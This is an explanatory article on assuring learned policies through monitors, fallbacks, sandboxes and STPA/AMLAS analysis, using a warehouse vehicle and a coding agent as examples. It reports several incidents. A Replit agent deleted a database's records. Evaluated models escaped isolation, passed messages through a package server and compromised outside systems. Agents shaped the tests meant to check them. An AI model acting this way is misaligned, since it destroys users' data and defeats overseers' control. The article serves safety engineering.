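# Assuring the safety of learned policies together with their sandboxes, actuators and monitors

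## What is being assured when a learned policy is put to work?

A learned policy is a trained model that maps observations to actions. For example, it might turn camera images into steering angles, or the text on a terminal into the next command to run. Its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Assurance means giving people good grounds to believe that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have done this for aircraft and medical equipment for decades, mostly on systems whose designers could explain why each part behaves as it does. Nobody can explain a learned policy in that detail, so the argument for its safety must depend heavily on what surrounds it: the brakes or software tools that carry out its actions, the checks on those actions, and the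 barriers that limit what they can affect.

### A warehouse vehicle and a coding agent

Suppose a driverless vehicle carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A neural network reads the camera images and sets steering and speed. A separate distance monitor reads a laser scanner and applies an emergency brake if something ahead is too close. Vehicles of this type are common. The international standard ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) covers the safety of driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. The protective functions that the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) charts from that standard include detection of people, braking, speed control and emergency stop. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a real autonomous forklift for construction sites with a similar design. When its sensors detect an obstacle in its path, it brakes to a standstill instead of planning a way round,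 and stays there until an operator tells it to resume.

"Too close" has a simple meaning in physics. The monitor must brake once the gap to the obstacle falls to

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\min}$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $t_r$ the delay between detection and braking, $a$ the deceleration that the brake can deliver, and $d_{\min}$ a fixed margin. (This treats the obstacle as standing still; the forklift's software also predicts how the obstacle will move.) With illustrative values of 2 m/s, 0.2 s, 2 m/s² and 0.5 m, the distance comes to 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.9 metres. The delay depends on the scanner and its computer, and the deceleration on the brake, the tyres, the load and the floor. The neural network enters the formula only through the speed it has chosen.

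The second system is a coding agent, a language model that receives a software task, such as repairing a program that fails a test, and works on it by issuing commands, reading the output and issuing more. Suppose that it works on a disposable copy of a company's project inside a sandbox, which is an enforced boundary on what a program can read, change or contact. Its four tools let it read a file, edit a file, run a command, and download packages from one approved server. It has no password to the company's live database. A checking program inspects each command before it runs. If it refuses a command, the session ends, the supervising software deletes the copy, and a human programmer takes over the task.

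### Why harm belongs to the loop

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, model an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. The warehouse camera senses light. Software turns the image into a more abstract description of the aisle, such as "person on the right", then chooses a steering angle and a speed, and the motors carry them out. Machine learning may do the understanding, the deciding or both. The cycle closes through the world outside the machine. The vehicle has moved and the person may have stepped back, so what the camera senses next depends partly on the last action.

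The coding agent's actions also change its later inputs. When it deletes a folder of temporary files, the next directory listing is shorter, and the agent bases its following command on that listing. If the folder were a shared network drive, exactly the same command would delete other people's work, so inspecting the model alone cannot show whether the deletion is harmful.

In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of finding hazards in a design, Leveson and Thomas (2018) call safety an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts interact and that no part has by itself. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which had to shut down its descent engines at touchdown. Sensors in its legs signalled touchdown, but also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software requirements did not mention these false signals, perhaps because the software was not supposed to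 be running then. But the software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated a false signal as touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no component had broken.

Leveson and Thomas also give the conditions for analyzing parts separately and combining the results. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, have no feedback loops, and interact only in ways that an analyst can examine one pair at a time. A deployed policy does not meet the feedback condition, because its actions affect what it observes next. Testing the model on a fixed set of images therefore does not establish how the vehicle will behave over an hour of its own driving.

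Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar position in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), though their main concern was misuse. A language model can be asked to write a persuasive email without receiving the web page it links to, which may be a shop or a trap. They thought the argument also held for accidents, though less strongly, and credited others with making it there. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected that the claim was too broad, since some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others belong to the system or its setting. That seems right, and it is compatible with the loop view. Better training helps because the driving network will send the vehicle towards people less often, but how often it does so and whether anyone gets hurt still depend on the aisle, the scanner and the brake.

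### What each part contributes

The policy performs the task, such as getting a pallet to the loading bay or a program through its test, and it is usually the part that engineers can say least about in advance. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes an increasingly common arrangement in which a check admits, modifies or rejects the actions that such an unverified component proposes, and a certified fallback can take control after a rejection. The general name for this is runtime assurance, which means keeping a system safe by monitoring an unverified component in operation and intervening, instead of proving it correct beforehand.

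The watching falls to a monitor, which checks either the state of the system or the actions that the policy proposes, and which can trigger an intervention. Engineers derive it from a written property. In the terms of *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), building a monitor turns a formally specified property into an executable observer of the running system. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025) contains a compact example for a heavy wheeled robot. Its monitoring layer compares the tracking error $e$, the gap between commanded and actual motion, with a permitted bound $o$ that tightens over time towards a fixed value, and computes

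$$\log\!\left(\frac{o^2}{o^2 - e^2}\right)$$

This is zero when the error is zero and grows without limit as the error approaches the bound. If the error exceeds the bound, the controller stops sending commands to the drive and the robot shuts down. The approach is attractive because the formula does not refer to the inside of a neural network, so the monitor can stay simple even as the policy becomes more complicated.

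A gate is a monitor that every action must pass before it reaches an actuator. The coding agent has a gate, because no command runs without approval. The warehouse vehicle's distance monitor is not a gate, because it only measures the gap ahead and the steering commands go through unchecked.

The fallback is the simpler, separately assured behaviour that takes over. For the vehicle it is braking to a standstill, and for the coding agent it is ending the session and discarding the copy. Stopping works as a fallback only in some settings. A forklift at rest is usually harmless, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

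Actuators turn a chosen action into an effect. On the vehicle they are the motors and the brake. For a software agent they are its tools and its credentials, the stored keys and passwords that let it act on other systems. Leveson and Thomas warn that a controller's command may arrive late or have no effect. A monitor that commands braking at the right moment gives no protection if the brake pads have worn out. TÜV Rheinland similarly notes that some protective functions on driverless trucks depend on the safe operation of the braking system and of person detection.

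Unlike a gate, the sandbox works without judging individual commands. If the gate wrongly approves a command to erase everything within reach, the sandbox still limits what that command can reach. Its nearest physical counterpart is a fenced area that people cannot enter while trucks are moving.

### Hazard, risk and operating domain

Leveson and Thomas start from losses, which are whatever the people concerned find unacceptable, such as an injury, a wrecked vehicle or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, as quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*, defines a hazard more loosely, as a real or potential condition that "could lead to" a mishap. The stricter definition is more useful for design because it specifies that designers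 should assume a worst-case environment.

A workable statement of a hazard in this sense is "the vehicle is travelling towards a person who is nearer than its stopping distance". Negating it gives a safety constraint, a condition that the whole system must meet: the vehicle must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. Analysts commonly make two mistakes when they state hazards. One is to write "brake failure", which is only one possible cause of a hazard, and those who do so tend to overlook the cases where the brake works and the vehicle still hits someone. The other is to write "the vehicle is moving", which describes something a vehicle has to do to be useful.

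Risk puts a size on the harm. *Definitions and Terminology* gives the definition that goes back to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711, the expected value of the severity of harm:

$$R = \sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th harmful outcome and $s_i$ is its severity. A scraped shelf costing €500 once in a thousand trips contributes €0.50 per trip, as does a €5 million disaster once in ten million trips. Few people would treat the two alike, which is one reason safety engineers estimate severity and probability separately before combining them.

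Any such estimate holds only under stated conditions. In the automotive industry, these are called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering society SAE, defines this as the conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function. They may concern weather, place, time of day or features of the road. The ISO specification *Road Vehicles* includes both static and dynamic attributes; in a warehouse, the width of an aisle would be static and the traffic in it dynamic. "Operating domain" is a broader term that also covers machines that don't use roads and programs that run only on computers. For the coding agent, it might specify the projects, the operating system and the kinds of task. McDermid and colleagues caution that it is unrealistic to assume an autonomous system always stays inside its domain, so its designers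 must also plan what happens when it leaves.

### Where the system ends

Someone has to decide what counts as "the system". According to *1.1.1 Defining system scope*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York in England, the assurance process does not consider anything outside that definition, and responsibility for it lies elsewhere. In practice, nobody may have taken on that responsibility.

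An analysis that draws the system boundary too narrowly can miss how harm occurs. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with lithium-ion batteries and a system to clear smoke from the cabin if one of them malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction in 2013, the same event shut down the unit that powered the smoke system, so its valves could not move. An analyst who studied the battery and the smoke system separately could have found both designs sensible. A narrow boundary can also exclude remedies. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that a definition limited to the model, filters and interface leaves out interventions such as operating protocols and staff training requirements. Some harms also cannot be detected by examining the software alone. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of predictive policing, where a designer who wants to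 detect discrimination may have to include the places the data came from and the places where police use the tool.

In the warehouse, assuring only the neural network leaves out the brake. Assuring the whole vehicle still leaves out the crew who stack a pallet so high that it blocks the scanner. For the coding agent, assuring only the model and the gate leaves out a live password that someone left in the project folder.

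The opposite error is to include things in the system that nobody on the project can influence. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power station, wind direction and the distance to a city both affect how many people a release of radioactive material would kill, but engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city. If they put both inside the system boundary, they end up with constraints that no one can enforce. They can control the release, so that is the hazard. Leveson and Thomas's rule is to include the parts over which the designers have some control. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies this rule to machine learning, where those parts include preparing the training data, evaluating the model and designing the user's interaction with it.

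McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, report from experience that it is difficult to assure a component once for every possible use, though doing so might seem safer and cheaper. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit at every wheel, at the rear wheels only, or with one on the rear axle and two in front. The motor was only one component, but it had so many possible uses that covering all the layouts took more analysis than covering one actual car.

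For the two running examples, a reasonable set of choices looks like this:

| | Warehouse vehicle | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Injury to a person | Destruction or leak of company data |
| Hazard | Vehicle travels towards a person nearer than its stopping distance | A command can alter or export data outside the disposable copy |
| Safety constraint | Vehicle can always stop before it reaches a person | Commands affect only the disposable copy |
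| Operating domain | Dry, level floor; marked aisles; speed up to 2 m/s; stated maximum load | Named projects; one operating system; no customer records in the copy |
| Inside the boundary | Network, scanner, monitor, brake, loading rules, maintenance | Model, gate, tools, credentials, sandbox, rules for granting access |
| Outside the boundary | Where people choose to walk | What outsiders publish as packages |

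The design has to tolerate whatever lies outside the boundary, or the operating domain has to exclude it. A large boundary can still be analysed in parts. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, proposes starting with individual subsystems, such as an agent together with the classifier that monitors its outputs. Developers would first ask how each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, and then how interactions between subsystems could do so.

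### Assurance from written requirements

For conventional software, engineers build much of this assurance from requirements. They start with a requirement for the whole system and refine it in steps until each piece is small enough to program and test. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft that comes too close to other objects on the ground. This can happen if the aircraft doesn't decelerate enough after landing, so it must slow down within a set number of seconds at no less than a set rate. The designers assign part of this requirement to a brake control unit, which must engage the brakes automatically on landing. The unit therefore needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, which switches that register weight on the wheels can provide.

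Each step carries a label that points back to the one above it. A reviewer can trace the automatic braking function up to the injury it helps to prevent, or start from the injury and work down to check that nothing is missing. The last steps are code and tests. The warehouse monitor fits this pattern well. Its safety constraint leads to a requirement to brake when the gap falls to 1.9 metres at 2 m/s, then to a few lines of code that compare two numbers, and then to tests with an obstacle at 1.8 metres and at 2.0. McDermid, Jia and Habli note that the evidence must be deeper and more rigorous when the consequences of a malfunction are worse.

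Tracing of this kind can show that the code matches the requirements, but not that the requirements were right. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in Moscow, in a crosswind, that its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. The software locks the thrust reversers until those switches signal that the aircraft is on the ground, so it kept them shut, as required. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and called for high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

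Engineers can trace the distance monitor, the brake controller and the sandbox's access rules to requirements in this way, and correct a requirement when an accident shows it was wrong. They cannot do this for the neural network that steers the vehicle, because its behaviour came from training and no part of it corresponds to a particular requirement.

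## If no one wrote down how the policy should behave, what is it checked against?

Aircraft software developers have to demonstrate a correspondence between requirements and code that a trained network lacks. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, they trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement that justifies it. The backward trace exposes code that nobody asked for.

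Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* why nobody can trace a trained network to a functional requirement. After training, the network is one long arithmetic expression in weights and biases, the numbers that the learning algorithm adjusted. If a reviewer picks one weight from the warehouse vehicle's steering network and reads off 0.0173, nobody can tell her which requirement that number serves, or what would go wrong if it were 0.0174.

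Developers working to DO-178C also measure how much of the source code their tests exercise, since a line that no test reaches may do something unintended. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) points out that a network's code has a very simple flow, while its behaviour depends on its weights. The paper cites an earlier finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage, so full coverage is almost worthless as evidence for a network.

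Car makers have a related problem with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers who follow it start from hazards, set safety goals, and refine those goals into requirements for hardware and software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) notes that this only works if each component's safety requirements are complete, because engineers verify each refinement against the one before. Nobody has a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. People seem to learn such categories partly from examples, which is also why engineers turned to machine learning.

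Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 remain usable when the specification is missing or the implementation is unreadable. They gave double weight to the highly recommended methods and averaged over the standard's four risk levels. With readable code but no specification, 50% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods remained usable. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the figures were 26% and 97%. They did not score systems that lack both a specification and readable code, such as the steering network. For these, at most about a quarter of verification methods and half of testing methods are likely to remain usable, since lacking both can hardly leave more methods usable than lacking either one.

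### Why a training set is not a specification

A training set of a hundred thousand labelled images gives the outputs that the developers want for those images only, so it is an incomplete substitute for a written specification. A written rule such as "brake when the gap falls to 1.9 metres" covers every gap, floor and obstacle that the vehicle will meet, including those nobody has imagined. Salay and Czarnecki add that training cannot count as verification either. The algorithm has fitted the model to the training examples, so agreement with them is close to guaranteed.

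They also warn that a model may learn incidental details of the training images, that dangerous cases are often rare and so under-represented, and that operating conditions may drift from those in which the developers collected the data.

Statistics can fill part of the gap. Vidot and colleagues describe bounds of the form

$$\Pr\big(\,|r - \hat r_S| \le \epsilon\,\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\hat r_S$ is the error rate on a sample $S$, $r$ is the error rate over all possible inputs, $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and $\epsilon$ is a margin that depends on the complexity of the model, the size of the sample and $\delta$. This is a real guarantee about cases outside the sample, but it concerns an average. An error rate of one in a thousand might consist entirely of people crouching behind pallets. The usual bounds also assume that the sample and the later inputs come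 from the same distribution, and a policy's own steering changes what its camera sees next.

Vidot and colleagues say that developers who use millions of images to build a runway detector are betting that the data will complete the requirements. The developers then have to describe the operating domain thoroughly and show that the images represent it, which is difficult in a different way from writing complete requirements.

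### Learned functions that already fit the rules

Machine learning can still be used on aircraft in some cases. DO-178C has five software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues examined Level D, which covers failures with minor effects, and concluded that a neural network can meet all of that level's objectives.

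They reach this conclusion by treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers write code directly. Engineers still can't trace the weights to anything, but the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D. Engineers then only need to write high-level requirements in ordinary text, test the finished software against them, and check that the tests cover them all. The argument assumes supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and a network that stops learning before it enters service.

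This seems to be a correct reading of the standard. The argument works because Level D requires little, but it doesn't supply the missing trace. It fails at Level C, which includes objectives for low-level requirements. It also depends on high-level requirements that someone can write, such as a minimum detection rate at a given distance.

How much assurance a component needs depends partly on the design around it. Failures of the steering network are serious if nothing else keeps the vehicle from hitting a person, but if other components reliably stop the vehicle in time, a bad steering command can at worst delay a pallet.

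### Specifying the harms

Engineers can leave "drive well" undefined and write down what must never happen. Such a rule can be very short and, unlike a training set, covers an unlimited set of situations. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas describe in their handbook, derives these rules in four steps.

The first step is to derive hazards from losses, and safety constraints from those hazards. In the two examples, the constraints are that the vehicle must always be able to stop before it reaches a person, and that the agent's commands must affect only the disposable copy.

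Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between people and components. In the warehouse, the network commands steering and speed, the monitor commands the emergency brake, and a supervisor commands the vehicle to resume after a stop. In the software case, the model issues commands, the gate approves or refuses them, and an administrator grants permissions. A programmer then merges the agent's edits from the disposable copy into the real project.

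In the third step they take each command and ask when it would cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call the answers unsafe control actions, and there are four ways for them to arise:

| How the command is unsafe | Warehouse vehicle | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Monitor does not brake with an obstacle inside the stopping distance | Gate does not refuse a command that writes to a shared drive |
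| Someone gives it | Network turns towards a person beside the vehicle at full speed | Model runs a script that uses a live password |
| It comes at the wrong time | Monitor brakes after the gap has become too short | Gate refuses a command that has already started |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Monitor releases the brake while the vehicle is still rolling | Administrator leaves a temporary permission in place after the task |

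The turning case shows that the warehouse design is flawed because nothing checks the steering. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 2 m/s and turns towards someone beside it, who is suddenly 1.2 metres in front. The monitor reacts at once, but the vehicle travels 0.4 metres before the brake takes effect. That leaves 0.8 metres for braking, and at a deceleration of 2 m/s² the vehicle hits the person at about 0.9 m/s, even though every component has worked as designed.

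One remedy is to limit speed whenever the scanner detects anything close to the side. For a gap of 1.2 metres and the same half-metre margin, the stopping formula gives a limit of about 1.3 m/s. The designers would need a scanner with a wide enough view, but they would not need to know why the network might turn.

The coding agent's commands can be harmless individually but dangerous in sequence. For example, the model might read a settings file containing a password, write a script that connects to a database, then run the script. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that this gap between approved operations and their combined outcome explains several recent incidents. In one, reported by Fortune, a Replit coding agent deleted 1,206 records of executives on the ninth day of an entrepreneur's work with it on a product. Huang thinks each step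 looked plausible by itself. STPA analysts would have to include the session's history in the context of the unsafe command, as in "runs a script *after reading a live password*".

The last step is to find scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen, or how a correct command could fail to take effect. For example, the monitor may assume a deceleration of 2 m/s² when a wet floor allows only 1 m/s², so the vehicle needs 2.9 metres to stop with its margin instead of 1.9. Engineers can find this wrong assumption by reading the monitor's code. The step is much less informative for the network, because they can only guess at conditions that might mislead it, such as glare or an unfamiliar type of trolley, and then test for them. STPA also gives no probabilities and covers only the losses that somebody named.

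### Giving each constraint to a component

Each unsafe action becomes a constraint when the analysts turn it round, and some component then has to enforce it. A sensible rule is to choose a component whose compliance people can check in the conventional way, and to leave the policy only what nothing else can do. Applied to the two examples, it gives an allocation like this:

| Constraint | Component | How people can check it |
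|---|---|---|
| Brake before the gap ahead falls below the stopping distance | Monitor | Trace the requirement to code; test with obstacles |
| Stay below 1.3 m/s with anything close to the side | Monitor | The same |
| Decelerate at 2 m/s² or more with the heaviest permitted load | Actuator (brake) | Measure on the real floor |
| Never exceed 2 m/s, whatever the network requests | Actuator (motor controller) | Trace and test |
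| Stay off the pedestrian walkway | Physical barrier, the vehicle's sandbox | Inspect the barrier |
| Choose routes that seldom need the emergency brake | Policy | Estimate from trials |
| No command writes or sends data outside the copy | Sandbox | Review access rules; try to break them |
| No command runs without approval | Monitor (gate) | Trace and test |
| The agent holds no credential that works outside the copy | Actuator (credentials) | List and review permissions |
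| Edits do what the task asked and nothing else | Policy, then human review | Test the code and read it |

Whether this works depends on how the constraint is worded. The monitor brakes for any obstacle, so it needs only a distance, although this means the vehicle also stops for an empty box. If it had to brake for people specifically, its designers would again face the problem of recognising pedestrians. Similarly, "affects only the copy" is easier to enforce than "does no damage to company data".

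In the Replit case, the entrepreneur made the opposite choice. He wrote his key constraints in capital letters in his instructions to the agent, which in effect left the policy alone to enforce them. A database permission that excluded deletion would have blocked it however the agent interpreted those instructions.

Human review, in the last row, is a weaker check than it looks. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how researchers from the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI applied three established safety methods to coding agents inside AI companies. Agents submit code with their own account of what they did and why, and reviewers tend to accept the stated intent. Over months, an agent's blind spots can also become part of the tests that are supposed to catch them. A programmer who reads the changes before the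 explanation would be a more independent check.

### AMLAS, a method for the learned component

Some constraints stay with the policy, and developers also need evidence that the policy meets them. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York process for collecting that evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which run alongside development. At each stage, developers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with their evidence, and the completed patterns together form a safety case for the component. If a stage fails, developers may have to return to an earlier one.

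Paterson and colleagues use the example of a network that detects road signs. They designed the method mainly for supervised learning. A policy that steers often comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and a reward function scores the results. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the method's stages to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* and named the result AMLAS-RL.

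| Stage | What developers do in AMLAS | What AMLAS-RL changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | State the component's role, its operating domain and the safety requirements it must meet | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into terms for machine-learning engineers, such as tolerable error rates | Judge whole sequences of actions |
| 3. Data | Specify and justify the data for training and testing | Write plans for training, internal tests and verification in place of datasets |
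| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | Record the reward function and any penalties |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on inputs outside the training data | Look beyond the reward and target dangerous situations |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component inside the complete system and log its errors | Log the sequence of states that led to each error |

Stage 2 changes because it is hard to say whether a single steering command is safe, whereas a sign detector's output can be checked against the right answer for each image. If the policy controls the whole vehicle, its requirements are largely the same as the vehicle's.

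The third stage changes most. In AMLAS, developers ask whether their data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For example, a security camera that runs all day needs training images from both day and night. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, so Imrie and colleagues apply the four properties to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator has to reproduce real dynamics, cover the operating domain, and generate sensor readings like those of the deployed machine. The training plan has to make the learner explore and, where necessary, revisit situations. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

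The coding agent fits neither version well. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with conventional components such as image classifiers, not large language models, and Imrie and colleagues wrote their version for machines that act in the physical world.

### A trial on a simulated vehicle

Imrie and colleagues tried AMLAS-RL on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach a goal past one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, which stood for anything that might damage the goods. All positions were random. The policy received 48 range readings and set the speed of each wheel. The vehicle had enough energy for 250 time steps.

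A hazard study produced three requirements. The vehicle should have at least a 60% probability of reaching the goal before its energy ran out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The reward grew as the vehicle approached the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

After training, the developers ran 1,000 random trials. The verification team then ran 500 of its own, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour and checked the requirements on that model with a program called PRISM.

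| | Required | Developers' tests | General verification | Start near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | at most 20 steps per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met every requirement except when it started near the obstacle, where it failed the first two. Imrie and colleagues therefore advised returning to Stage 3 and never carried out Stage 6. Random trials had hidden this weakness, so the result is good evidence for having a separate team run targeted tests.

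The numbers are weaker evidence about the vehicle than they look. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could well be 58%. The 57.6% from 250 trials has a margin of about six points, so it doesn't prove a failure either. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but the results give only averages. An average of 15.94 steps is possible in principle even if three missions in four exceed 20.

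The published formal properties also contain a mistake. They swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results clearly follow the intended meaning. But a model checker tests whatever formula it is given, so someone still has to check that the formula expresses the requirement.

The developers measured a collision on roughly one trip in thirteen, which a real warehouse would not accept. AMLAS-RL organises the evidence for a requirement, such as the collision limit, but takes the requirement itself as given. If the policy can do no better, another component should enforce the collision constraint. Imrie and colleagues mention one option for a later cycle, a shield that replaces the policy's action with a predefined safe one at run time.

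### Does this work for highly capable AI?

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's own safety assurance community, doubts that these methods carry over to advanced AI. To use them, an engineer must draw a system boundary, describe the environment in which the safety claim holds, and decide what counts as harm. Long argues that for advanced AI, these tasks raise unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

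An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates the boundary problem. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, Autio (2026) describes how models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got round the controls that isolated them. They used a package server to exchange messages, pooled their findings across supposedly independent runs, and went on to compromise parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Autio asks whether "the agent" in this case was the trained weights, one running copy, or the whole group that communicated through the server.

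A safety engineer can reply that the boundary follows control, so nobody has to settle what an agent is. The designers controlled every run and the server, so all of them belong inside the boundary. STPA would then treat "a run leaves a message that another run can read" as an unsafe action, and a server that accepts no uploads from agents would prevent it. The same applies to the coding agent in the running example, which also has a package server. However, this reply is easier to give in hindsight, because analysts draw the control structure from the channels they know about, and the models had made a new one.

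Engineers can respond to an unspecified environment by narrowing the safety claim. Paterson and colleagues insist that such a claim only makes sense for a particular system in a particular context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise define a safety case for frontier AI in terms of deployment "in a given context". An agent that repairs failing tests in named projects has such a context. But if a system is offered for any task on any computer, its operating domain excludes almost nothing, so restricting the claim to that domain barely narrows it. Long also notes that safety arguments usually concern intended use and set adversarial use aside. A policy that looks for ways round its own controls while its user does nothing wrong doesn't clearly fit either category. Engineers can treat the policy as an intruder, as security specialists would, but then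 their safety argument can't rely on its good behaviour.

Harm is perhaps the easiest of the three for engineers, because STPA needs only a list of losses, not a general definition. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis suggests that such methods can produce useful findings about AI companies without a theory of agency. Help Net Security reports that public documents named a role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit finished, but no role that could withdraw it. A company may have filled that gap privately. Long's objection hardly applies to the gap, because it is one of management.

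Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further than Long, arguing that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. AMLAS contains no answer to this objection. The allocation provides a better one, because most of the constraints on the coding agent apply to files, credentials and network connections, and engineers can check those without understanding the model. The exception is the rule that the agent's edits must do the assigned task and nothing else. A reviewer can catch clumsy violations of that rule, but Long's objection still applies to a model that writes subtler code than the reviewer can follow.

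## Can a monitor and a fallback make an unverified policy safe?

Under the allocation above, the steering network has to choose sensible routes, while the monitor and the brake have to keep the vehicle from hitting anyone, even if the network gives the worst possible command at the worst moment. Control engineers have a standard design for this, and they can prove that it works under conditions that don't involve the policy's internals.

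### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the design Simplex. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed it in the mid-1990s for industrial computer systems. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains, an unverified controller does the task, and a verified fallback controller does something simple that keeps the system safe. A monitor watches the system, and a switch selects which controller's commands reach the actuators. In the warehouse, the steering network is the unverified controller, and the fallback brakes to a standstill.

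The monitor cannot wait until the vehicle is about to break its safety constraint. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, so it still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but no brake can stop it in time. The monitor therefore needs a smaller set of states than the set that satisfies the rule.

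The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback could take over and satisfy the constraint from then on. The set depends on the fallback, so a vehicle with better brakes has a larger one.

Each decision then has four steps:

1. The monitor measures the state of the system.
2. The policy proposes an action.
3. The monitor predicts the state at the next decision if that action goes ahead.
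4. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the switch lets the action through. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

An action that passes this check is viable, because it keeps the system safe and leaves the fallback able to keep it safe.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee needs five conditions:

- The system starts in the recoverable set, and no state in that set breaks the safety constraint.
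- The fallback, once in control, keeps the system in the set.
- The monitor's prediction allows for everything that could happen before the next decision.
- The monitor's measurements are correct, or wrong by no more than a margin that the designers have allowed for.
- The monitor, switch and actuators all respond in time.

The proof is by induction over decision steps. Let $R$ be the recoverable set and $x_k$ the state at step $k$, and suppose that $x_k$ is in $R$. If the monitor accepts the policy's action, $x_{k+1}$ is in $R$, because the monitor accepts only actions that keep the next state in $R$. If it rejects the action, the fallback acts instead, and it also keeps the state in $R$. Since the system starts in $R$, it stays there at every step and never breaks the constraint.

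The proof uses the policy only as a source of proposals, so it applies whether they come from a neural network, a pilot or a random number generator. The hard part is finding $R$ and showing that a real machine meets the five conditions. For instance, a monitor that sometimes misses an obstacle breaks the fourth condition, so the guarantee holds only with some probability.

Engineers can find $R$ in two ways. They can calculate the whole set in advance, which Hobbs and colleagues call the explicit approach. This leaves little to compute during operation, but it becomes intractable for complicated systems and often yields a set that is smaller than necessary. In the implicit approach, the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted next state and checks that it reaches a small set of states already known to be safe, such as "stationary, with nothing touching the vehicle". This approach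 adapts more easily to a changing environment, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead the simulation runs.

### How early the vehicle must brake

A vehicle larger than the warehouse truck crosses a yard at speed $v$. Its monitor checks the gap to a stationary obstacle ahead every $T$ seconds. The policy can accelerate the vehicle at up to $b$. The brake takes $L$ seconds to act after the command, then slows the vehicle at rate $a$.

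If the fallback takes over now, the vehicle needs a distance of

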